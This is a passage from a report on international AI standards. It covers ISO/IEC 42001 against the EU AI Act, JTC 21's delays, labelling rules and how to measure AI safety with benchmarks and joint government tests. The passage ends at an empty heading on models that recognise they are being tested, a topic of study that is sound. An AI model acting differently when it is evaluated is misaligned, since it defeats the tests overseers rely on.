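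Joint declarations are weak evidence against a race, because they take little effort to make. ISO, IEC and the ITU issued a statement on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025, at a summit with more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). China also brought up AI standards at a meeting of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC in August 2026 (Shenzhen Government Online, 2026). Day-to-day work is stronger evidence. Chinese experts edit documents in a committee with an American secretariat, and the European Commission and ETSI both have formal links with that committee. A Chinese official and the European industry figure John Higgins also co-lead an AI standards programme at the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation (World Internet Conference, 2026).

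Companies further complicate the national picture, since one company can have employees in several delegations. The United States Studies Centre thinks such a company could have more influence than some countries. Huawei at first hired experienced Western specialists to represent it in standards bodies. Multinational companies prefer one set of rules to many, so they have reason to resist a complete split in standards even when their governments don't.

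A split could still come from outside the existing standards committees. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States and its partners have worked through a separate network of government AI institutes, which started in 2024 without China and published common practices for automated testing in February 2026. Neither group is a formal standards body, but if governments begin to take test methods from their own group instead of SC 42, the evidence for a contest between blocs will be much stronger than it is now.

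Countries outside the three blocs have less say, whichever bloc wins. Okolo and Raji argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards that other nations must adapt to. SC 42 reports that a third of its member countries are developing nations, but South Africa is the only one of these besides China that holds any of the 19 listed posts.

### A comparison of 24 countries

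In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published an assessment of how well 24 countries are prepared to govern advanced AI. Chinese institutions supplied the writing group, but one of the three leaders was from the University of Cambridge, and the contributors included BSI, SaferAI and Huawei. One of its 22 indicators measures the capacity to set and update standards. It asks whether a country:

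- has published national AI standards, including word-for-word copies of international ones;
- is a participating member of SC 42;
- has a scheme to certify or test AI;
- has published, revised or reviewed AI standards since 2024;
- has a public plan for AI standards.

A country that meets all five conditions goes into the top tier, S. Tier A requires national standards, participation in SC 42 and any one of the other three conditions. Based on evidence up to the end of August 2026, about two thirds of the countries reached one of these two tiers. The World Internet Conference did not combine the indicators into a ranking of countries, and it assessed France, Germany and Italy separately rather than the EU as a whole.

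The conditions are clear and other researchers can check them, but they are easy to meet. A country could reach tier A by copying one ISO standard, joining SC 42 and publishing a plan, without proposing any text of its own. The indicator therefore measures whether a country has a standards system, but not whether it helps write the rules.

It doesn't measure safety either. On another indicator, which covers limits on what AI systems may do and the power to suspend them, only about a fifth of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers. Many governments have evidently found it easier to organise standards work than to set up ways to stop a dangerous system.

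## Comparisons of standards across jurisdictions

Researchers and standards bodies have judged whether AI standards are converging mostly by comparing their texts. The texts increasingly use the same terms and recommend similar ways for a company to organise its work on AI. They differ more on which harms count and on what a company must prove to a regulator, and those differences matter most when a law relies on the standard.

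### How standards converge

A country can adopt an international text word for word. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) is the international management-system standard for AI with an Australian number. In Europe, a single adoption covers all 34 of CEN's member countries. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) lists these members, including Britain, Serbia and Türkiye, which are outside the EU. According to ETUC, Europe has adopted ISO/IEC texts on AI terminology, machine learning and risk management in this way.

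Two organisations can also keep their own texts and publish a table, often called a crosswalk, that matches the clauses of one text to those of the other. This is quick because neither organisation has to change its text.

Governments can also accept each other's tests. Article 39 of the AI Act lets assessment bodies outside the EU check AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. These bodies would still apply EU requirements, so an exporter avoids a second assessment, but the two jurisdictions' rules stay as different as before. Hiring tools usually have no outside test to recognise, because the provider assesses them itself. Faveri and colleagues report that the network of government AI safety institutes aims partly to promote recognition of each other's risk assessments. Recognising a foreign assessment takes more trust than adopting a foreign standard, because a government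 can read the standard but has to take the tester's word for much of the work.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to worldwide use than any other AI standard. Its text, which CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* reproduces, applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so both the maker of a diagnostic tool and the hospital that buys it can follow the standard.

The company first writes an AI policy and sets its own objectives for AI. The policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. The company then decides how to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, identifies risks that could help or hinder its objectives, and estimates their likelihood and consequences for itself, individuals and society.

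To deal with the risks, the company chooses controls, which are measures such as checking suppliers or documenting where data came from. An annex lists some controls, and the company may omit any of them if it justifies the omission in writing. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. Audits and management reviews follow, and the company corrects any problems they reveal.

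IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* points out that the company also decides what to monitor and measure. Two developers of hiring tools could therefore hold the same certificate even if one tracks error rates for women and men and the other tracks complaints from employers, who rarely learn about good candidates the tool screened out.

### Why the Commission rejected it for Article 17

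The Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements. The Commission nevertheless rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because of its concept of risk and its purpose.

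ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, so unexpectedly high sales are a risk. The AI Act defines risk only in terms of harm. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) notes that the Act's definition agrees with ISO Guide 51, ISO's guide for safety standards. Medical device makers already use that definition. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) traces their risk standard, ISO 14971, to Guide 51, but traces ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, to a different guide written for managing an enterprise. The disagreement therefore exists within ISO too, between people who make products safe and people who manage organisations.

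Suppose the developer of the earlier hiring tool, which wrongly rejects 12 per cent of suitable women and 8 per cent of suitable men, finds this gap before launch. About 10,000 suitable women will apply through the tool each year, and retraining it would cost 300,000 euros.

| | Risk to the developer | Risk to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | A lawsuit and lost customers | Suitable women lose the chance of a job |
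| **Size** | A 2% chance of losing €5 million, or €100,000 on average | 400 more women wrongly rejected each year than at the men's rate |
| **Main question** | Does retraining cost more than it saves the developer? | Can the developer reduce the harm by redesigning the tool? |
| **Likely decision** | Launch now | Retrain first |

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, a provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, even if lawsuits are unlikely. It must then add safeguards against the remaining risks and give users information and, where appropriate, training.

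A developer that considered only its own losses would also fall short of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires it to assess the consequences for individuals. A note in the standard allows a company to use the Guide 51 definition. A conscientious developer could follow ISO/IEC 42001 and decide to retrain the tool, but a less conscientious one could also follow it by recording the 400 women, comparing that number with criteria it had set itself, and having a manager accept the risk. The AI Act doesn't set an acceptable number of wrongly rejected women either, though an authority can challenge the provider's judgment.

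The Commission also objects that ISO/IEC 42001 has a different purpose from the management system that Article 17 requires. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation use AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives, whereas the Article 17 system must make sure that each high-risk product complies with the Act. The draft of EN 18286, the European replacement, therefore treats quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers.

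In *EN 18286*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain what the differences between that standard and ISO/IEC 42001 mean in practice for customers of BSI, the British standards body. They rate the overlap as high for leadership, planning, staff and documents. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the compliance strategy or the communication with authorities that Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires, and it requires monitoring of the organisation's performance, whereas the Act requires monitoring of each product after sale. BSI sells audits and training for such standards, so it gains if customers believe they need both. But *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, also concluded that parts of ISO/IEC 42001 were reusable even though its aims did not match the Act's.

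*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) seems more favourable. It says ISO/IEC 42001 provides essential elements for meeting the Act's duties on risk and quality management, but acknowledges that the standard doesn't directly address specific EU requirements. A company that starts from ISO/IEC 42001 can save a good deal of work and still have no presumption of conformity with the Act.

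CEN-CENELEC still adopted the international standard as *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), which is dated 18 March, about four months before the adoption of EN 18286. BSI publishes British editions of both. The international standard does not count towards compliance with the AI Act unless the Commission cites it, though a buyer who sees "EN" on a certificate could easily assume that it does.

### What a crosswalk can hide

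NIST has published a table that matches its AI Risk Management Framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Nearly every item in the framework has a counterpart in the draft, which looks like strong convergence.

Some of the table's matches between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are loose. One item in NIST's framework requires a company to demonstrate that a system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely. The table matches this to ISO/IEC 42001's provisions on event logs, monitoring, verification and risk assessment, but a company could do all four and find that its system is dangerous. Another item requires companies to evaluate fairness and bias, and the table matches it to assessing effects on individuals and society. A developer could assess those effects without comparing error rates for women and men.

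Two tables can also differ on the same standard. NIST lists a control in ISO/IEC 42001 on communicating incidents, whereas the BSI comparison leaves the space for reporting serious incidents blank. The control calls for a company to plan how it will tell users about incidents, while Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious ones to an authority, normally within 15 days. Both tables are defensible, because the result depends on how similar the person filling in the table thinks two provisions must be to count as a match.

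NIST has produced similar crosswalks with Singapore, in 2023, and Japan, in 2024. Agencies usually publish such tables to show that their frameworks are compatible, so they are less likely to publish tables full of gaps. The tables help a company that already follows one framework find the related parts of another. Researchers could test whether practice has converged by giving the same hiring tool and its records to auditors in several countries and comparing their verdicts.

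### Labels on AI-generated content

China, the EU and California all require some form of hidden label on AI-generated images, but they differ on visible labels and on who chooses the method.

China's national standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438, has been compulsory since September 2025. The height of the visible label text on an image must be at least 5 per cent of the image's shortest side, which is 50 pixels on an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. The file's metadata must contain set fields, including one that identifies the service that produced the file. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

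Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it. Providers can choose the method, provided it is effective and reliable as far as technically feasible. Whoever publishes a deepfake generally has to disclose that it is artificial. California's 2024 law requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure and offer users a visible one. Many Western companies record a file's origin with C2PA, an industry format.

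All three jurisdictions require labelling of AI content, but their rules differ in practice and somewhat in purpose. An image can carry both Chinese metadata and C2PA data, so the hidden labels add little cost. The visible labels require a company to design its product differently for China. China's rules are meant to help viewers recognise AI content, and the record-keeping they require also helps officials trace who obtained unlabelled content.

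### Why standards diverge

Jurisdictions split over ISO/IEC 42001 largely because their legal aims differ. Industrial policy can also divide jurisdictions with the same aims. For example, Chinese experts wanted to publish their national guidance on generative AI before the international version.

Distrust is harder to identify. Faveri and colleagues blame the geopolitical climate for weaker collaboration between the European committees and ISO/IEC. In September 2024 ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context". The objections to the international texts that the Commission had presented in May 2024 are a sufficient reason for that decision, though the phrase could also be a polite way to describe distrust. CEN's *AI Risk Management*, the resulting European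 draft, deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as the Act requires.

The copyright dispute that followed the Public.Resource.Org judgment is another obstacle, and it has nothing to do with safety.

### World trade rules

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade favours convergence. Article 2.4 requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim such as safety. Article 2.5 adds an incentive, because a regulation that has such an aim and follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

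The EU lost a case under these rules in 2002. The EU let traders use the name "sardines" for only one species, found mainly in European waters, while an international food standard allowed Peru to sell a related Pacific fish under a name such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru, but held that the complaining country must prove that the international standard is effective and appropriate.

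A country that challenged the AI Act for ignoring ISO/IEC 42001 would have a harder task than Peru did, because it would need to show that a standard letting companies set their own risk criteria gives applicants and patients the protection the Act is meant to provide. The agreement also covers only goods, and companies sell many AI systems as online services, for which the trade rules on standards are weaker. World trade law therefore puts some pressure on governments to explain why they depart from an international standard, but leaves them considerable room to do so.

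### The costs of difference and of agreement

Duplicated compliance burdens small companies most. If each additional set of rules costs a company 300,000 euros a year, five sets cost 1.5 million. That is 1.5 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of 100 million euros, but half the revenue of a start-up with 3 million, so the start-up will probably stay in one market.

Faveri and colleagues make this argument with an example from mobile phones. In the 1990s the world split between two incompatible network technologies, and small manufacturers could not afford to support both. The comparison exaggerates the problem for AI management standards, because a company can reuse most of its policies and records under a second standard, whereas a phone built for one network didn't work on the other. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and two of the report's advisers work for Microsoft.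 Both companies would benefit from fewer sets of rules, but so would small exporters.

The size of the trade barrier is unknown. Faveri and colleagues cite an estimate that effective digital trade rules raise the flow of digital trade by 11 to 44 per cent in successive years. That range is for digital trade rules in general, so it is of little use for estimating what common AI standards would add.

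Agreement also has drawbacks, because a text that has to suit dozens of countries tends to omit whatever a large group of them rejects or leave the hard choice to its users. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice to users by requiring each organisation to adopt a "vision of risk adapted to its context". That wording helped make the standard usable everywhere, but it is also a large part of why the Commission could not use it.

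A mistake in a common test also affects every country that uses it. Suppose three countries each test the same hiring tool, and each test has a 20 per cent chance of missing the tool's bias. If the tests are different enough for their errors to be independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If the countries share one test, the chance is 20 per cent. Real tests often rely on similar data and methods, so using different tests helps less than this example suggests, and a warning in one country helps other countries only if their authorities hear about it.

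Governments could avoid much of the duplication by agreeing on definitions, document formats and incident reports, while keeping some variety in their tests. A company would then describe its system once, and one country's test could still catch a fault that another's missed.

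## Records of how long standards take

A common standard is of little use if it arrives after companies have replaced the systems it was written for. Standards bodies publish dates for many steps of their work, so outsiders can check how fast they work. But the dates don't explain the delays, since either a hard technical problem or a stubborn company can delay a committee by six months.

### Commercial stakes and delay at the IETF

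The best evidence on what determines how long standards take comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's protocols and keeps its drafts and mailing lists in public archives. For *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; final version 2012), Simcoe collected the 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. During those years the internet became commercial, and the share of IETF participants who came from companies rose from about half to more than 80 per cent.

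Simcoe measured delay as the number of days between a draft's first submission and its last revision, and commercial stakes as the share of company addresses on the working group's mailing list in the year before the draft arrived. Simcoe called this share the "suit-to-beard ratio".

Companies may also be drawn to difficult topics, which take longer anyway. To allow for this, Simcoe used a control group of documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing them as standards, such as experimental ideas and advice for engineers. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but a company loses little if one is published. Standards took 774 days on average, and unendorsed documents took 595.

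Standards took longer in working groups with a higher share of company addresses, while unendorsed documents took about as long as in other groups. Each additional percentage point in the company share added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to the unendorsed documents. The share grew by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months.

The effect falls to 5.4 days when Simcoe compares only documents from the same working group, and rises to 12.3 days after a correction for authors who give up on making a controversial draft a standard and publish it without endorsement. The effect was strongest for applications and data transport, where companies had new products to protect, and close to zero in at least one other field.

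Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer than those in the control group. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade, because a company can give way in one committee in return for a favour in another. This suggests that making AI committees more inclusive may also make them slower.

The results fit the prediction that higher stakes prolong a war of attrition, although in Simcoe's model some delay is useful because the designs improve while people bargain. Applying the 7.8 days to JTC 21 would be a mistake because IETF members mostly disagreed about which protocol to adopt and eventually needed a common one, whereas a company facing a safety law may be happy with no standard.

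### Where the six years go

European standards that support a law take much longer than the IETF's did. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* divides the process into stages and gives average durations for 2024.

| Stage | Responsible | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | Commission | 1.7 years |
| Drafting a new European text | CEN and CENELEC | 3.1 years |
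| Drafting a text based on ISO or IEC work | CEN and CENELEC | 4.4 years |
| Submitting the standard and citing it | Both | 1.2 years |

The Commission's average for the whole process is 6.1 years. CEN-CENELEC published the breakdown after speakers at a European Parliament meeting in March 2026 mentioned a figure of eight years. It wanted to show that the Commission causes much of the delay. Its best evidence is that ordinary European standards, which nobody checks against a law, take only 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft. It concludes that harmonised standards take longer mainly because of the extra checks.

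That is only partly convincing. The difference in drafting time for new European texts is about half a year, and the checks may not account for all of it. More money depends on a standard with legal effect, so given Simcoe's results, we would expect longer arguments about it even without the checks.

The difference is much larger, about 1.8 years, for texts based on ISO or IEC work, even though much of the wording already exists. The subjects may differ, but the figures suggest that adapting an international text to EU law can take longer than writing a new one. This gives some support to JTC 21's decision to write its own standard on quality management.

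### JTC 21's record

The European Ombudsman dates the Commission's request for AI standards to 22 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. Lumenova AI (2025), a software vendor, gives the dates of the public enquiry on EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates of the standard's adoption and legal effect.

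| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| August 2025 | JTC 21 misses its deadline |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry on EN 18286 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |

The first standard therefore took almost 41 months from request to citation, about as long as the AI Act took to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force. The European average from request to citation was longer, at 4.3 years (about 52 months) in 2024.

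But EN 18286 is the first of a batch, so its timeline is weak evidence of how long the rest will take. JTC 21 also had a head start, since it had existed for almost two years when the request arrived.

The AI standards specialist Adam Leon Smith attributes the missed deadline partly to the size and diversity of the committee and partly to a timetable that was tight from the start. The Commission had also asked for standards on subjects that had no established practice. Standards have been delayed in better understood fields too. The revision of the European cement standard has taken over a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment.

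As of October 2026, none of the other requested AI standards had gained legal effect. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, reached public enquiry only that month. EN 18286 took 50 weeks from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the bias standard would gain legal effect between mid-September and mid-October 2027. Developers would then have seven to eleven weeks to adapt before the rules for hiring tools start to apply, and even a modest delay could leave them without a bias standard to rely on when the rules take effect.

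### The emergency measures

CEN and CENELEC wanted the main AI standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026. Their technical boards gave six late drafts to a small group of active experts, put new projects on hold, and allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the national bodies had approved it at the public enquiry. According to ETUC, the boards acknowledged that some of the postponed projects met a real market need.

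Some JTC 21 experts objected to the drafting group. They had good reason to worry, because the working groups can comment on a draft only after others have chosen its structure and definitions. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the EU-funded organisations and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone.

Skipping the formal vote weakens that reply, because JTC 21 then leaves comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard, which it starts preparing after it publishes the first. Anyone can still comment, but too late to change the version that companies will rely on first. If a trade union found a serious gap in the bias standard, the gap would remain in that version unless the national bodies rejected the whole draft.

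EN 18286 went to a formal vote, which closed 20 weeks after the enquiry. Publishing the standard straight after the enquiry could have saved most of that time, but JTC 21 would have had to leave every technical correction for later.

The measures have missed their target, because a draft that entered a 12-week enquiry in October 2026 can hardly be available by the end of that year. They may still have helped, but nobody knows how late the drafts would have been without them.

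### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies complained that they would have to comply without standards, and many countries had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules.

Under the proposal, the rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they would start 12 months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the final text dropped the link to standards and kept the two dates.

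Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that industry groups mostly supported a delay. Two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a year after the standards were in place. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates to depend on the standards. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates and got them. The European Economic and Social Committee, which brings together employers, unions and other groups, also supported waiting for the standards.

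The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay, and non-profits told the Commission it was unnecessary. Shortly before the proposal appeared, a coalition of civil society groups and trade unions called on the EU not to reopen the AI Act.

Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote is a poor measure of support for the delay, because the same text banned AI systems that create sexual images of children or of identifiable people without their consent, and few members would have wanted to vote against that ban.

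Companies had a fair case for delay, because without standards a small developer has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and then defend its answer to an authority. But delay also harms the people the rules protect, and the Commission did not estimate that harm. Niestadt reports that the Commission put the savings to business from the new timetable at between 68 and 204 million euros, and carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

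The effect will last well beyond 2027 for some products, because developers have gained 16 more months to launch hiring tools under the exemption for models already on the market.

Fixed dates give companies a better incentive than the Commission's first version, which could have rewarded them for delay in JTC 21. But the dates CCIA Europe asked for were also the latest the Commission had proposed, so companies got both certainty and the longest delay on offer. In 2027 they may remember that legislators once moved the date because a deadline was missed.

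### AI progress in 41 months

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Over the 41 months between the Commission's request and the first citation, that rate gives

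13^(41/12) ≈ 6,400.

A task that cost 6,400 euros in May 2023 would cost about one euro in October 2026.

This figure is only an illustration. Compounding magnifies any error in the annual rate, so if the true rate were 6.5-fold instead of 13-fold, the total would be about 600. Rates also vary widely between tests. In Epoch AI's example of a PhD-level science test, the cost per question fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year.

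The bigger problem is that the calculation tracks the price of an existing ability, not what the newest models can do. A 6,400-fold drop in the price of running a hiring tool doesn't make it 6,400 times more likely to discriminate. The price still matters to a regulator, because cheap models let many more employers screen every applicant and let small firms build the tools.

Parts of a standard also become outdated at different speeds. A clause that requires a company to name the person responsible for complaints will work as well in 2030 as it did in 2023, but one that prescribes a particular set of test questions may be useless within a year because every new model answers them all correctly. Researchers could better measure obsolescence by applying a standard to a few current products and calculating the share of its clauses that no longer fit.

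### What faster methods cost

One way to keep up with changes in AI is to write standards that don't depend on a particular technology. EN 18286, a process standard, was the first to be completed, and it doesn't need a new edition whenever developers change the type of model they use. The drawback is imprecision, since each developer still chooses its own test for bias. Process standards can also be slow to write, as the year-long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 showed.

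A committee could also move the parts of a standard that go out of date quickly into a separate document. For example, the standard could require a test for bias, and a short companion document, revised every year, would describe the test. But many of the important decisions would then be made in the companion document, and a consumer group that can barely follow one revision every five years would have to follow one every year.

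Under the Commission's proposal of 6 October 2026 for a new standardisation regulation, companies could use interim documents to support a claim that they comply with a law while the full standard is still being prepared. According to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited's president, Davide Galli, welcomed a related idea, the citation of technical specifications, because small firms could get the presumption of conformity sooner. However, companies may build their procedures around the interim text and then resist changes to it. An authority also has less reason to presume that companies following the text comply with the law if fewer people have examined it.

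Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a quick alternative to a standard, in a little over nine months. But the code brings no presumption of conformity, and it is easier to write a text quickly when less depends on it.

The proposed regulation goes further than interim documents. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the regulation would set clearer deadlines, allow more use of specifications from outside the European system, and let other standards organisations help with urgent or specialised work. The Commission estimates that these measures would together cut the average time from six years to four.

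The averages for 2024 show how ambitious this is. Orgalim, an association of technology industries, has asked for a limit of nine to 12 months on requests, according to Ashton's *European product act*. CEN-CENELEC has stopped submitting finished standards in quarterly batches, a practice that added 0.3 years, and the Commission has cut its citation time by 0.2 years. The table assumes both savings and an EU limit of one year on requests, and shows how much faster the committees would have to write a new European text to bring the total down to four years.

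| Stage | 2024 average | Needed for four years |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| Drafting | 3.1 years | 2.3 years |
| Submission and citation | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| **Total** | **6.0 years** | **4.0 years** |

The committees would have to draft standards for safety laws in less than the 2.6 years they now need for ordinary ones. They could hold shorter consultations or adopt text that somebody else has written. Both make it harder for outsiders to influence the result.

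The Commission wants to prevent this by strengthening the duty of standards bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. But three small-business groups, Small Business Standards (SBS), SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, fear that the proposal would limit their role to standards that support EU laws, and that free access to those standards would use up money that now pays for their experts. Their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (SBS, 2026), published on 3 December, calls for stronger representation.

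Bringing in more standards organisations could also worsen the shortage of experts. Orgalim argues that the number of recognised European bodies should stay the same because companies don't have enough specialists to send to more of them. A trade union with four people for all its standards work would find it even harder. Ashton reports that the consumer organisation ANEC prefers a permanent, independent body of legal and technical experts within the Commission. Such a body could assess standards against fundamental rights without depending on volunteers, but it would need a new budget and staff.

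Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the regulation, so it will probably come too late for JTC 21's current drafts. It could also have only a modest effect on later AI standards. A four-year average that includes a year for the request leaves three years from request to citation, only about five months less than EN 18286 took.

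## Studies of whether AI safety can be measured

Even if standards committees worked faster, they would still need tests to write into their standards. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which shows that legislators knew nobody had settled how to measure it. Researchers have since examined the existing tests, and many of their findings are discouraging for anyone who has to write a requirement.

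### What a testable requirement needs

Electrical safety has mature tests. To check the insulation of a metal kettle, a technician applies 500 volts between the live parts and the casing and measures the resistance. A common minimum is one million ohms. At that resistance, mains electricity at 230 volts would drive about 0.23 milliamperes through the insulation, and most people feel nothing below about 0.5 milliamperes.

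| | Kettle insulation | "The model is robust" |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined quantity** | Resistance in ohms | Could refer to typing errors, unusual inputs or deliberate attacks |
| **Repeatable procedure** | A set voltage between set points | Varies with the questions, prompts and settings |
| **Known uncertainty** | The meter's error, from calibration | Often missing from published results |
| **Agreement between laboratories** | Laboratories measure the same sample and compare | A few joint exercises so far |
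| **Threshold tied to harm** | A current too small to feel | No agreed value |

The European Commission wants much the same from harmonised standards. In its checklist, it asks for reproducible tests that show compliance "in an objectively verifiable manner". A standard that only requires a system to be "robust" doesn't provide such tests.

A committee could satisfy the checklist with a very narrow test, such as requiring a hiring tool to give a CV the same score after someone misspells one word in a hundred. Any laboratory could repeat that test, but a tool could pass it and still fail on every CV with an unusual layout.

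### What benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, which is the degree to which they measure the properties they are said to measure. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks tested properties that researchers define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review covers published research, so the private tests of companies and governments may be better or worse.

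Benchmarks also contain mistakes. About 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, have errors, according to Understanding AI, so a model that answers correctly can't score much more than 93 per cent. The best model scored 43.9 per cent in 2020. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 per cent in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting the score. A standard that required 80 per cent in 2020 would have excluded every language model in its first year, but hardly any leading model by the time of its five-year review.

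The size of a test matters as much as its content. For example, a hiring tool might wrongly reject 12 per cent of suitable women and 8 per cent of suitable men, a gap of 4 percentage points. If its developer tests it on 100 suitable women and 100 suitable men, the margin of error on the gap is about 8 points, and the developer will probably find no significant difference. With 1,000 of each, the margin falls to about 2.6 points and the test will usually detect the gap. A standard that requires a bias test but sets no sample size therefore gives developers an incentive to test too few people.

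AI 800-3, a NIST report on statistics, addresses the related mistake of confusing a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark with its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Asking the same 200 questions ten times improves the estimate of the first much more than the estimate of the second. NIST applied a statistical method that separates the two to results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. It also estimates how hard each question is, but it can't establish that the questions test the right thing.

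### How testing conditions change the score

Two laboratories can test the same model correctly and report very different results. If an AI agent succeeds at a hacking task in 20 per cent of attempts, one laboratory may report that average. Another may give the agent ten attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds, so it should expect a result of 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent, if the attempts are independent. The 89 per cent figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the 20 per cent figure is more relevant to a company that needs the job done on the first attempt.

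Test settings also affect results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the network of government AI institutes that the United States and its partners set up, warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosting services. Its answers can vary even when testers set randomness to zero, and more reasoning time generally raises scores. The document therefore advises evaluators to record these settings and whether the model's safeguards were on.

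Evaluators also have to choose between giving every model the same prompt and adjusting the prompt for each model. Using the same prompt is fair, but it may underestimate a model that handles that prompt badly. Adjusting the prompt gives a better measure of what each model can do, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting may end up fitting the prompt to the test questions. The network suggests adjusting the prompt on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and reporting results only for the rest, a method familiar from statistics. Where another language model grades the answers, evaluators should check a sample of its grades against human judgement.

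This guidance covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, agents that carry out long tasks, how likely a model is to misbehave, and whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The governments have agreed on the easier part first, but regulators of the most capable models most need results from the areas left out.

The network has also run joint exercises, much as electrical laboratories compare their measurements of the same sample. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described its pilot as a "proof-of-concept". The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot, which covered a single model. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, which studied how well models follow safety rules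 in different languages. That exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, and both people and a language model graded the answers.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists the exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The United States helped lead the pilot but is not among the named participants in the second and third exercises.

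All three exercises aimed mainly to improve testing methods. In a mature field, laboratories also measure how much their results for the same sample typically differ, so that a regulator knows how much to trust a certificate from abroad. If one country's test of a hiring tool finds a gap of 4 points and another's finds 1, a regulator needs to know whether laboratories usually differ by that much.

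### When a model recognises the test

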